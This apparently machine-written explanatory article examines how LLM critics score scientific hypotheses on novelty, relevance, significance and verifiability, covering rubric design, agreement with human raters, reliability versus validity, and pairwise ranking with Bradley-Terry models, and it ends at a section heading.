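# How reliably language models score hypotheses for novelty, verifiability, relevance and significance

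## What a critic does when it scores a hypothesis

A scientific hypothesis is a proposed claim, not yet established, that researchers could investigate. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write hypotheses far faster than laboratories can test them. Many hypothesis-generating systems therefore include a critic, which many papers call an LLM judge, to score each hypothesis. The critic is either a second language model or the same model given different instructions. Critics often score hypotheses on four dimensions from *Large Language Models as Biomedical Hypothesis Generators* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Novelty is how much the hypothesis adds to what is already known or proposed, relevance is how closely it bears on the topic, and significance is how much it would matter if it held. Verifiability is how well available methods or data could test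 the hypothesis, not how likely it is to be true.

Ke, George and colleagues (2025), in *BIODISCO*, describe an example from their system BioDisco, which writes biomedical hypotheses. They entered the topic "Role of GPR153 in vascular injury and disease". GPR153 is a receptor on the cells of blood vessels, and biologists do not know which molecule activates it. The system searched the PubMed index of biomedical papers, wrote a short background summary, and retrieved related genes and diseases from a database of known biological links. It used these to produce a first hypothesis that activating GPR153 in the muscle cells of the vessel wall increases the expression of inflammatory genes through the YAP/TAZ signalling pathway, and that this promotes neointima, the new tissue that narrows a vessel after injury.

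The critic then received the hypothesis, the background summary, the papers that the search had found, and a rubric. A rubric is a set of written definitions and score levels. This one posed a question for each dimension and set a scale from 0 (no merit) to 5 (exceptional), with an instruction to withhold the 5 if there was any reservation. The critic returned four numbers, a sentence of reasoning for each, and a total:

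| Dimension | Score |
|---|---|
| Novelty | 4 |
| Relevance | 5 |
| Significance | 4 |
| Verifiability | 4 |
| Total | 17 out of 20 |

The critic's stated reason for giving verifiability a 4 is sensible. Genetic manipulation could test the idea, but the surrounding regulatory network would make the effect hard to isolate. The reason Ke and colleagues report for the 5 on relevance, strong therapeutic interest in vascular injury, is really an argument for significance. The total of 17 doesn't show how the hypothesis scored on each criterion, since three 5s and a 2 for verifiability would give the same total.

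Critics differ in the information they receive. In *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026), a system that generates hypotheses from a changing literature, the novelty critic receives only the hypothesis and the papers it cites. BioDisco's critic also receives a background summary and search results. Both produce a novelty score, but judging whether a hypothesis is new compared with a supplied summary is different from judging whether it is new compared with whatever a model retains from its training.

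### Why word overlap gave way to critics

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that a hypothesis can't be checked for correctness when a system proposes it, so a rating is used instead. *A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery* (Alkan, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers first rated hypotheses with BLEU and ROUGE, two measures of word overlap borrowed from machine translation and text summarisation. Both compare a generated text with a reference text, here usually the hypothesis from a real paper. BLEU counts how many of the generated text's short word sequences also occur in the reference, and ROUGE measures how much of the reference's wording appears in the generated text.

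These measures have been criticized for assuming a single correct answer, and *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), another survey, repeats the objection. The assumption is tolerable for translation, where good versions of a sentence resemble each other. But a research topic can have many good hypotheses, and an excellent one may share almost no phrases with the published one.

*Large Language Models are Zero Shot Hypothesis Proposers* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports both word-overlap scores and human ratings. Various models wrote hypotheses from the backgrounds in 200 pairs of background and hypothesis, taken from biomedical papers published in August 2023. PMC-LLaMA, a model trained on medical text, had the highest overlap, with a BLEU score of 22.4, but human raters gave its hypotheses an average of 1.88 out of 3, third from the bottom among the ten model set-ups they rated. The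 set-up they rated highest, a version of Llama 2 with an average of 2.33, had a BLEU score of 7.6. In one published example, PMC-LLaMA was asked for hypotheses about heart tissue after an infarction and returned a sentence from the background almost unchanged. This suggests how overlap can mislead, since such copying picks up the vocabulary of the reference without proposing anything.

To compare the measures more closely, Qi and colleagues computed correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1 they match perfectly in this respect, at 0 one doesn't help predict the other (at least along a straight line), and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. Pearson's r uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's ρ uses only their rank order. Neither changes if a critic scores every hypothesis too high by the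 same amount. If experts give three hypotheses 1, 2 and 3 and a critic gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 even though every score is two points too high.

Three raters with a biomedical background scored 100 examples per set-up. A ChatGPT critic's scores correlated strongly with the raters' average scores, at 0.73 to 0.97 depending on the set-up. Word-overlap metrics were nearly useless here, with correlations from −0.58 to 0.32 for BLEU and from −0.47 to 0.29 for ROUGE-L.

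Later figures are more modest. *IdeaScientist* (2026) compares critics with two experts on 50 research proposals, which are longer than single hypotheses. The two experts' scores correlated at 0.56, and the three best critics correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. *IdeaScientist* treats these figures as grounds for using critics as a reasonable proxy. The comparison slightly favors the critics, because an average of two people is less noisy than either person alone. A third expert who correlated with each of the two at 0.56 would correlate with their average at about 0.63, though with 50 proposals, the small gap between the critics' figures and 0.63 could be chance. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.31 between a critic and the mean of three human raters on the quality of research ideas, against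 0.50 between humans. It used 20 ideas, too few to rule out a true correlation of zero between the critic and the raters.

### Three uses of the scores, and what an error costs

Researchers use critics' scores to compare systems, choose which hypotheses to pursue, and guide revisions. A scoring error that is harmless in one of these uses can be ruinous in another.

*Mechanist* (2026), a paper on a system for research into the inner workings of AI models, compared three systems that each wrote ten hypotheses in each of four domains. All three used Claude Opus 4.8 as the underlying model, and GPT-5.6-sol scored the hypotheses for novelty, impact and testability. Such a comparison depends only on the differences between the systems' average scores, so a critic that is equally generous to all of them doesn't affect the result. Random error mostly averages out too. Over each system's 40 hypotheses,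 the random part of the average is about a sixth of what it is in a single score.

A critic that favours one system's writing style can rank a worse system above a better one. Suppose a critic passes 90% of good hypotheses and 30% of bad ones, the illustrative rates used in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). If half of system A's hypotheses are good and 60% of system B's are, the critic passes 60% of A's and 66% of B's. The gap shrinks from ten points to six, but B still ranks first. If A writes so fluently that the critic passes half of its bad hypotheses, A's pass rate rises to 70% and it overtakes B. Scoring thousands more hypotheses would only make the wrong result look more certain. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that statistical corrections can fail in the same way. If a correction assumes the same error rates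 for both systems when they differ, the estimate can favour the wrong system with high apparent confidence. Such an error leads to a false claim in the literature about which method works.

Selection matters because models produce hypotheses quickly while laboratory tests are slow and expensive, so scientists need to know what to test first (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *LLM4SR*). BioDisco returns its highest-scoring hypotheses to the user. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports that Google's Co-Scientist runs a tournament among its hypotheses and refines them as it goes. For selection, the critic must correctly rank candidates for the same topic, and averaging over topics does not help. A wrong choice wastes an experiment and may also reject a better hypothesis, an error that goes unnoticed because nobody tests the rejected candidates.

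A critic's scores can look decent overall and still be poor at identifying the best of several candidates. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied a GPT-5 critic on 5,000 chatbot prompts with four candidate answers each. The same arithmetic applies to hypotheses. The critic's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Part of the overall correlation arose because some prompts drew better answers than others, which doesn't help identify the best answer to any one prompt. Choosing by the critic's scores captured 21% of the improvement that perfect choice would have brought over choosing at random. Ties made this worse, since 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt had identical scores. In Landesberg's example, four candidates have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70,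 0.69 and 0.68. If the critic ties them all, the choice is random and the expected quality is 0.74.

Errors in the critic's scores can affect the hypothesis itself, because the scores determine what gets revised. BioDisco's instructions tell another component, the reviewer, to look for any dimension with a score of 3 or less. If there is none, it must pick a dimension with a 4, taking novelty first, then significance, relevance and verifiability. The GPR153 hypothesis had three 4s, so the system tried to make it more novel. Had the critic given novelty a 5 and verifiability a 3, the system would have looked for ways to test the hypothesis instead. The critic then scores the rewritten text, so whatever it wrongly rewards can accumulate over the rounds. Ke and colleagues themselves warn of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An experiment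 could provide an independent check, but Luo and colleagues found that feedback on whether a hypothesis is valid comes almost entirely from models' own judgement, because running an experiment for each candidate costs too much.

### Pairwise accuracy and the level of chance

Because selection depends on the order of the hypotheses, many studies report pairwise accuracy instead of a correlation. Pairwise accuracy is the share of hypothesis pairs for which the critic's choice matches the reference label, such as an expert's choice. Random guessing would match on half the pairs, so an accuracy of 60% is only 10 percentage points above chance.

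If both sets of scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of r corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of ½ + arcsin(r)/π. A correlation of 0.5 then corresponds to an accuracy of about 67%, and a correlation of 0.27 to about 59%. Real scores are less smoothly distributed, but the conversion helps in comparing studies that report different statistics.

When a critic must pick the better of two hypotheses, random guessing is right 50% of the time. If the critic may also answer "tie", and only an exact match counts as correct, random guessing is right a third of the time. If researchers leave ties out, a critic can score well by picking a winner only on easy pairs. Landesberg's critic agreed with the reference on 67.6% of the pairs where neither had a tie, but its score fell to 55.2% when unresolved ties counted as half right. Chance also depends on the number of candidates. The same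 critic found the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated scores of the same hypothesis agree, and validity is how well a score measures the quality it is named after. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, links poor reliability to random error, which makes results vary from one run to the next, and poor validity to systematic error.

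A critic could score novelty by counting gene names without its users knowing. It would give a 5 to a hypothesis that restates a textbook finding and mentions five genes, and a 2 to a new idea about two genes. These scores would be perfectly reliable, since they would stay the same over a hundred runs, but they would be useless as a measure of novelty.

Reliability often appears as a number between 0 and 1. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) explains that at 0.7, true differences in quality account for 70% of the variation in scores and measurement error accounts for 30%. But the stable differences a critic measures may not be differences in quality. For the gene-counting critic, they are differences in gene count, so high reliability does not guarantee validity. Low reliability does limit validity. In standard measurement theory, a score cannot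 correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability, so a critic with a reliability of 0.7 could reach a correlation of at most about 0.84, even with a perfect measure of novelty.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a critic can be stable simply because it doesn't respond to changes that matter. They asked seven critics whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and then edited the claims. Some edits altered only the style, so the verdict should not have changed. Others made a claim broader or more certain, for example by cutting "may" from "may improve", and human annotators confirmed the direction of the change. When set to comparable levels of stability, the critics kept their verdict after 94.5% of the style edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the substantive edits.

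Sometimes the problem is the set-up around the critic. *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* reports falsifiability scores between 7.7 and 7.9 out of 10 for every system compared. All the systems had to fill in the same form, with fields for details of the claim. A completed form looks testable, so the scores reflected the form rather than the hypotheses.

The novelty score for the GPR153 hypothesis also has a validity problem. The critic gave the hypothesis a 4 because it linked the receptor to the YAP/TAZ pathway and to neointima in vascular muscle cells. *Orphan receptor GPR153 facilitates vascular damage responses* (Shao, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that link. Removing the receptor from the muscle cells of mice reduced neointima after injury and weakened the rise in inflammatory markers; in human cells, reducing the receptor lowered YAP and TAZ levels. BioDisco's own search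 had retrieved this paper before the critic gave its score. The background summary also named YAP/TAZ among the pathways through which GPR153 acts in vascular injury, and the rubric defined novelty as ideas not present in the background. Noise does not explain the mistake, since a critic that returned the same 4 on every run would have been just as wrong. One case cannot show how often this happens.

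## Writing the rubric

The four dimensions come from a rubric that Qi and colleagues published in November 2023 and reused in an extended paper in July 2024. They wanted to know whether language models could propose biomedical hypotheses at all. ChatGPT summarised published papers into pairs, each containing a few statements of background and a few of hypothesis. The 200 test pairs were too recent for the tested models to have learned them. Another 2,700 pairs, most of them for training, came from before January 2023. The 2023 paper names ChatGPT as the critic and the 2024 paper names GPT-4, but both report the same scores for this dataset.

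Qi and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT's summaries need further checking for accuracy. In one published example, the first "hypothesis" attributed to the source paper is that remote monitoring of heart patients will become more common.

The critic received a separate prompt for each dimension. Each prompt contained the background, the hypothesis, and instructions to act as an expert in biomedicine and give a step-by-step explanation followed by a whole number from 0 to 3. The table paraphrases the questions from the 2024 paper and the lowest and highest levels from the prompts.

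| Dimension | Question in the paper | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Does it add new information or perspectives? | Paraphrases the background | New insights beyond the background |
| Relevance | How closely does it relate to the topic? | No relevance | Strongly related |
| Significance | How much does it help to understand or address the problem? | Common knowledge | Significant insights beyond the background |
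| Verifiability | Can existing methods or data test it? | Future work cannot verify it | Future work is very likely to verify it |

For every dimension, a 1 means "slight" and a 2 means "moderate", with no further definition.

### Faults in the wording

Each prompt defines a score of 0, but the line that sets the answer format lists only 1, 2 and 3. A critic that followed that line would have to give a bare paraphrase a 1 for novelty. The published averages suggest that the critic often gave 0 anyway. MedAlpaca, a model trained on medical text, averaged 0.55 for novelty when its prompt contained no examples. Since all other scores are at least 1, at least 45% of its scores must have been 0, though some of these could be unreadable answers recorded as 0. The line may still have raised some borderline hypotheses from 0 to 1, which would overrate the weakest ones.

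The verifiability prompt has a more serious fault. The paper's question is about testing, but the top level describes a hypothesis that is "very likely to be verified in future work". "Verified" can mean tested or shown to be true, and a critic could easily choose the second meaning. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, give an example of an improbable hypothesis: drinking two litres of soda a day improves memory in older adults. Researchers could test this easily, so its improbability should not lower its verifiability score. But a critic who takes "verified" to mean "shown to be true" would score it lower, because no one expects the test to confirm it.

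A scoring example from Qi and colleagues shows a critic making this mistake. The background already stated that remote monitoring of implanted heart devices leads to earlier detection of problems and better patient outcomes. The generated hypothesis was that advances in monitoring had improved outcomes, with fewer hospital stays and deaths, by allowing earlier detection, and it added that studies supported this. The critic gave it 3 for verifiability, partly because it had "a strong likelihood of being confirmed". It also gave 3 for relevance, 3 for significance and 2 for novelty, a total of 11 out of 12 for a hypothesis that mostly restated its background.

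Qi and colleagues cite *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) for their metrics. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues built a system that looks for differences between two collections of texts, such as patients' reports on two drugs, and they measured each claim's validity on the texts themselves. If "mentions feelings of paranoia" is true of 30% of the reports on drug A and 10% of those on drug B, its validity is 0.2. Relevance, novelty and significance were rated separately. Qi and colleagues had no such data for their biomedical hypotheses, so their rubric has no separate measure of truth, but the wording of verifiability still includes a judgement about truth.

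Significance similarly overlaps with novelty. Its lowest level is common knowledge and its highest is significant insight "beyond the background", so both levels partly describe how new the hypothesis is. A new but trivial claim could score well on both dimensions. Still, the critic's scores for the two were not interchangeable, since prompt changes often moved their averages in opposite directions.

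### What the critic needs to know

Novelty depends on what other people have already published, so it can't be judged from the hypothesis alone. The prompt compares the hypothesis only with the background, so a textbook fact missing from the background could earn a 3. A better criterion for the top score would be that none of the supplied papers states or directly implies the proposed relationship. The critic should also have to name the closest paper and say what the hypothesis adds to it. That would make the score easier to check, although its accuracy would still be limited by the set of papers supplied.

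Critics can usually judge relevance from the text alone, provided that it includes the question the hypothesis is meant to answer. But they may draw the boundaries of "slight" and "moderate" differently. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by giving an example for each level. If the goal is to compare the writing styles of two sets of essays, "write in first person" scores 2, the highest level. "Use the word 'I'" scores 1 because it is only a clue to style, and "argue for abortion" scores 0. A top level for hypotheses could read: "If true, the hypothesis would answer the stated question, at least in part." With this wording, a paraphrase of the background would no longer get full marks just for sharing its subject.

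Judging significance requires knowledge of the field, such as which questions are open and what people would do differently if they had the answer. A hypothesis rarely contains this information, and its own claims of importance are poor evidence. *Mechanist* includes the potential value of resolving the question in impact. This is broader than how much the hypothesis would matter if it were true, since a negative result can also be valuable. A rubric should define significance as one or the other. For the top score, it could require the critic to name a theory, treatment or research decision that the result would change.

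A hypothesis is verifiable if it makes a definite prediction and the methods, data or patients needed to test it exist. A critic can judge the first part from the text but needs outside knowledge to judge the second. *Mechanist* covers both by requiring a specific, falsifiable prediction that a feasible experiment with measurable outcomes could test. The following entry applies this to the 0 to 3 scale, with examples based on the heart-monitoring case.

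To score verifiability, judge whether researchers could test this hypothesis with methods or data available now. Before scoring, describe a test and a result that would count against it. Ignore how likely the hypothesis is to be true. Answer with 0, 1, 2 or 3.

| Score | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No result would clearly count against it. | Wearable devices have an important place in cardiology. |
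| 1 | A result could count against it, but the outcome, the comparison or the expected direction is missing. | Remote monitoring improves outcomes for heart patients. |
| 2 | It states all three, but the test needs methods, data or participants that are not available now. | People who wear a smartwatch from age 20 have fewer strokes after age 70 than people who never wear one. |
| 3 | It states all three, and available methods or data could test it. | Patients with remotely monitored heart implants spend fewer days in hospital over a year than patients checked only at a clinic. |

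As worded, the soda hypothesis would score only 1, because it doesn't say what the comparison group drinks. If it specified a group that drinks water, it would score 3, however implausible it is. Critics can agree more easily on whether a comparison is missing than on whether a hypothesis is "moderately" verifiable. The entry is an illustration, and critics might still let plausibility affect the score. Researchers can test this by giving the critic pairs of hypotheses that are equally testable but not equally plausible, and seeing whether the scores differ. Bao and colleagues did something comparable with people by requiring scientists to answer three practice questions correctly, one for each dimension, before they could rate anything.

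### The trade-off between novelty and verifiability

The best-known result from this rubric concerns examples in the prompt. Qi and colleagues had each model write hypotheses in three ways: with no examples, with five pairs chosen at random from the training set, and with five pairs chosen because they resembled the new background. These are the average scores for gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time:

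| Examples in the prompt | Novelty | Relevance | Significance | Verifiability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.42 | 2.63 | 1.58 | 1.97 | 1.90 |
| Five at random | 1.22 | 2.57 | 1.84 | 2.03 | 1.92 |
| Five similar | 1.02 | 2.61 | 1.85 | 2.36 | 1.96 |

Using similar examples lowered the model's novelty score by 0.40 points and raised its verifiability score by 0.39. The models are old now, but the result still shows that a change can improve one dimension while worsening another.

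Adding examples to the prompt lowered novelty and raised verifiability in eleven of twelve comparisons, which covered six general-purpose models and two kinds of examples. The 2024 paper adds a second dataset, whose pairs GPT-4 wrote, and there both changes occurred in only seven of twelve comparisons. Llama-2-70b is the clearest exception, since random examples raised both of its scores on both datasets. Examples also raised the novelty scores of the two medical models, which were very low without them. Fine-tuning, or further training on the background-hypothesis pairs, had much the same effect as examples. It lowered WizardLM-13B's novelty score from 1.62 to 0.97 and raised its verifiability score from 1.90 to 2.26.

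Qi and colleagues attribute the trade-off to uncertainty, suggesting that examples narrow the range of hypotheses a model generates. They estimated uncertainty from how much the hypotheses overlapped in wording. With examples, the hypotheses were more alike and scored lower on novelty but higher on verifiability.

The wording of the rubric may also have contributed to the gain from examples. The examples could have led the models to make claims closer to what was already known, and a critic that read "verified" as "confirmed" would score those claims higher. The published scores aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart. Scoring the same hypotheses again with verifiability levels that don't mention truth would help, because the gain should shrink if the wording was responsible.

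Some evidence suggests that a rubric's wording only partly explains why ratings on different criteria are related. Bao and colleagues had scientists rate how feasible a hypothesis was to test separately from how likely it was to be true. The scientists still tended to rate hypotheses that more closely resembled their own ideas as more feasible and more probable, but less novel.

When a single model could search PubMed, its novelty score fell from 1.23 to 0.78 or 0.57, depending on the search method, and its verifiability score fell slightly. A group of models with separate roles, including an analyst, a scientist and a critic, scored 1.35 for novelty without search and 1.52 with it. The group's average over all four dimensions was almost the same in both cases, at 2.09 without search and 2.07 with it.

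### What an average hides

The average score for gpt-3.5-turbo rose by only 0.06 when the model received similar examples, because the loss in novelty cancelled the gain in verifiability. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the examples made little difference. Averages can also rank models differently than a user would. Llama-2-70b without examples averaged 2.04, just below the 2.07 of OpenChat with similar examples. But Llama scored 1.86 for novelty and OpenChat only 1.16, so a researcher looking for new ideas would probably prefer Llama.

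An average also lets strengths make up for a fatal weakness. A hypothesis with three 3s and a 0 for verifiability averages 2.25, so it ranks above one with four 2s. If no one can test the first hypothesis, its novelty is of little use to a laboratory.

Equal weights do not give the dimensions equal influence on the total score. Across the general-purpose models and all three kinds of prompt, average relevance on the first dataset ranged only from 2.40 to 2.76, while average novelty ranged from 0.97 to 1.95. Relevance therefore did little to distinguish one combination of model and prompt from another, even though it carried a quarter of the weight.

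Scientists also don't seem to weight the qualities equally. Bao and colleagues collected 25,139 sets of ratings, in which scientists scored AI-generated hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability and then said how likely they were to pursue each one. With the other ratings held constant, an extra point of probability went with a 0.31-point increase in willingness to pursue the hypothesis, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Raising novelty by a point and lowering probability by a point would leave an equal-weight average unchanged but make the hypothesis less attractive to these scientists.

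Those figures should not simply become the weights in a new formula. The statistical model explained only about 40% of the variation in willingness, and probability counted for more in biology and medicine than in social science. The figures also describe what scientists choose to work on, which may differ from what is best for science. Bao and colleagues interpret the preference for probable hypotheses as risk aversion.

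It is safer to keep the four scores separate and decide how to use them for each task. A laboratory choosing its next experiment might first remove hypotheses with low relevance or verifiability, then rank the rest by significance. A group looking for unusual ideas might rank by novelty instead. If a single number is unavoidable, the four scores should appear beside it.

### Other rubrics and the missing question of truth

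Other researchers have divided the qualities of a hypothesis differently. The table includes ResearchAgent, a system that generates research ideas, as Luo and colleagues classify it in their survey.

| Rubric | Newness | Testability | Importance | Truth | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Novelty | Verifiability | Significance | Only in the wording of verifiability | Relevance |
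| Zhong and colleagues | Novelty | None | Significance | Validity, measured on data | Relevance |
| Bao and colleagues | Novelty | Feasibility | Only in the wording of novelty | Probability | Willingness to pursue |
| *Mechanist* | Novelty | Testability | Impact | None | None |
| ResearchAgent | Novelty | None | None | Validity, judged by a model | Clarity |

The same word can mean different things in different rows. Zhong and colleagues define novelty as how difficult a discovery is to generate. Bao and colleagues combine newness with importance: their highest novelty level requires an unconventional line of reasoning and "new, impactful, and interesting implications" if the hypothesis is confirmed. Novelty could instead be split into three questions: whether anyone has proposed the idea before (originality), whether it addresses a known gap, and whether an expert would have found it obvious.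 Combining a common drug with a random gene might be original without addressing any gap. The next routine experiment in a series might fill a gap and still be obvious.

Luo and colleagues found that researchers often use "validity" and "feasibility" interchangeably, although validity is about whether a claim matches reality and feasibility is about whether something can be done in practice. They also note that language models tend to write hypotheses with too little detail, which is a reason to score clarity. The four-part rubric has no separate score for clarity, but the verifiability entry above catches some vague hypotheses by requiring an outcome, a comparison and a direction.

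Adding dimensions to a rubric doesn't guarantee more information. *SciNets* (2026), which describes a system that connects concepts across papers, reports separate scores for feasibility and testability on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored its own hypotheses, and over six research questions the two averages never differed by more than 0.05. The hypotheses may have been about as feasible as they were testable, or the model may have failed to distinguish the two. *SciNets* treats these scores as signs of how the model evaluates its own output, not as objective measures of quality.

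Scientists seem to distinguish between novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues trained models to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher. In biology, a model trained only on novelty ratings was right on 64% of novelty comparisons, but on only 45% of feasibility comparisons and 49% of probability comparisons. If the three ratings had reflected one general impression of quality, the model should have done better on the other two. The ratings still overlapped somewhat, since a model trained only on probability ratings was also right on 62% of novelty comparisons.

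The largest omission from the four-part rubric is the probability that the hypothesis is true. A hypothesis can be new, relevant, important and easy to test, and still be almost certainly false. Someone choosing experiments needs to know that probability. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how Adam, an early robot scientist that studied yeast genes, used such probabilities. Adam chose experiments that would distinguish between competing hypotheses, ran them, and revised the probability of each hypothesis from the results.

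The probability that a hypothesis is true needs its own entry in the rubric because a higher value is not always better. If an experiment can settle for certain whether the hypothesis is true, its expected information in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is that probability. This is 1 bit when p is 50% but only 0.29 bits when p is 95%, because the result is nearly known in advance. A critic that gives top marks to hypotheses that are "very likely to be verified" can therefore favour the experiments from which researchers would learn least.

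If significance means how much a hypothesis would matter if it were true, the hypothesis's expected value is its probability multiplied by its significance. A 10% chance of a finding worth 100 units has an expected value of 10, while an 80% chance of a finding worth 5 units has an expected value of 4. Adding a probability score to a significance score does not give the expected value.

The entry for probability should call for a percentage and leave out other qualities. The scale used by Bao and colleagues sensibly places an even chance of being true at its midpoint, 5 out of 9. But its lowest level also covers incoherent hypotheses, and its instructions say that a probable hypothesis "should be intuitive". A rater who followed that instruction would mark down some true hypotheses for being surprising.

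## Choosing between single scores and comparisons

In direct scoring, a critic gives each hypothesis a score without seeing the others. In pairwise comparison, the critic sees two hypotheses and picks the better one on some dimension. A tournament combines many pairwise comparisons into a ranking. Luo and colleagues tabulated 21 hypothesis-generating methods, and nine of them rank their candidates in some way.

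Scoring 100 hypotheses directly takes only 100 scorings per dimension. Comparing every pair of n hypotheses takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for 10 hypotheses and 4,950 for 100. A knockout tournament finds a winner among 64 hypotheses in only 63 matches, but a single bad verdict can eliminate the best one. If the critic has a 70% chance of picking the best hypothesis in each match, that hypothesis wins all six rounds only 12% of the time. Rating systems such as Elo, described below, reduce this risk by continuing to compare hypotheses after they lose a match.

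Comparisons show which hypothesis is best, but not whether any is good enough. If ten candidates are all untestable, one still comes first. A direct score can show whether a hypothesis is good enough if its levels have a fixed meaning, such as "available methods or data could test it". Comparisons can too, if one of the competitors is a known standard. *Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization* (2025) describes a system whose critic compares each generated hypothesis with the abstract of a real paper on the same question. But an abstract differs from a hypothesis in style and detail, so the critic may be responding to those differences.

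A laboratory can also combine the two methods. It could score 100 hypotheses directly, discard those with low relevance or verifiability, and compare only the ten most promising of the rest with each other. This would take 45 comparisons instead of the 4,950 needed to compare all 100 with each other.

Researchers have to decide how to handle ties with either method. Direct scoring on a short scale produces many ties, as it did with Landesberg's critic. In pairwise comparison, researchers can let the critic answer "tie" or force it to pick a winner, but a forced pick may be arbitrary when the hypotheses are equally good.

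### Five versions of BioDisco, scored both ways

Ke and colleagues used both methods to find out which parts of BioDisco improve its hypotheses. They compared GPT-4.1 alone, a multi-agent version in which the model plays several roles, and the full system. Two further versions had the roles plus either the search tools or the revision loop. Each version wrote one hypothesis for each of 100 topics, ranging from oncology to ageing. A critic then scored them directly on the 0 to 3 rubric from Qi and colleagues, with these average results:

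| Version | Novelty | Relevance | Significance | Verifiability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 1.38 | 3.00 | 1.89 | 2.82 | 2.27 |
| Multi-agent | 2.06 | 3.00 | 2.48 | 2.70 | 2.56 |
| Multi-agent with tools | 2.43 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.46 | 2.60 |
| Multi-agent with revision | 2.46 | 2.99 | 2.50 | 2.44 | 2.60 |
| Full BioDisco | 2.54 | 2.99 | 2.55 | 2.54 | 2.66 |

Almost every hypothesis got full marks for relevance, so relevance scores could not be used to distinguish the versions. Overall scores ranged only from 2.27 to 2.66, partly because verifiability fell from 2.82 to 2.54 while novelty rose from 1.38 to 2.54. Significance scores also varied little, and two versions averaged 2.50 with a standard deviation of 0.00, which means practically all of their 200 hypotheses got the same score.

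For the pairwise test, a critic compared hypotheses from different versions and named a winner or a tie on each dimension. Five versions make ten pairs per topic, or 1,000 pairs over 100 topics. The versions differed clearly on novelty and significance. GPT-4.1 alone did worst, the multi-agent structure helped, tools and revision each helped further, and the full system did best. No version clearly won on relevance or verifiability.

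Ke and colleagues conclude that direct scores may miss subtle improvements that comparisons can detect. Their numbers only partly support this. With 100 hypotheses per version, even small differences in the average scores can be larger than chance would produce. The published standard deviations imply that the novelty gap of 0.08 between the full system and the version with revision alone is about four times its standard error, the typical size of a chance error. The drop in verifiability from GPT-4.1 alone to the full system is about six times its standard error, yet the comparisons showed no clear difference in verifiability. Direct scoring may have detected a real decline that the comparisons missed, or it may have reflected a quirk of the critic. The test can't show which method was more accurate, because experts rated only a separate, smaller set of hypotheses.

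The two methods also overlapped, because the pairwise prompt told the critic to score both hypotheses from 0 to 3 before choosing. If both got a 3 for relevance, the natural verdict was a tie, so the comparison had the same ceiling as the direct scale. Comparing hypotheses also does not remove a critic's biases and can make them worse. Side-by-side scoring has increased critics' preference for generated research questions.

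### From verdicts to a ranking

To turn the verdicts into a ranking with margins of error, Ke and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. The model gives each competitor i a positive strength sᵢ and assumes that i beats j with probability sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ). The odds of a win are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, which here is sᵢ/sⱼ. If bᵢ is the natural logarithm of sᵢ, then

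log odds(i beats j) = bᵢ − bⱼ

A difference in strength of 0 means each side wins half the time, and a difference of 1 means the stronger side wins 73% of the time. Differences add up, so if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A leads C by 2 and should win 88% of their matches. The model can therefore rank competitors that have never met. It fits badly if the critic prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of strengths can produce that pattern.

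Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Only differences between strengths matter, so the analyst can set one strength to zero. Ke and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each side. They also tried a version of the model that gives ties their own probability, and the results were very similar.

A critic may favour whichever hypothesis it reads first. The model can allow for this order effect with one more term, a:

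log odds(i beats j) = a + bᵢ − bⱼ

Here i is the hypothesis in first position. If the two hypotheses are equally strong, bᵢ − bⱼ is zero and the log odds are a, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). For novelty, the fitted value of a was 0.80, so the first of two equally novel hypotheses would win about 69% of the time, counting ties as half wins.

| Dimension | Order term a | Standard error | Wins for the first of two equals |
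|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.80 | 0.36 | 69% |
| Relevance | 0.08 | 0.14 | 52% |
| Significance | 0.07 | 0.24 | 52% |
| Verifiability | 0.44 | 0.15 | 61% |

The estimated effect for novelty is large but imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 82%, while the one for verifiability runs from 54% to 68%. The data show no clear order effect on significance, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

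The margins of error are probably somewhat too narrow, because the model treats the comparisons as independent even though each hypothesis appears in four of them. An unusually good hypothesis could win all four, and the model would count those wins as four separate pieces of evidence for the version that wrote it.

### Asking in both orders

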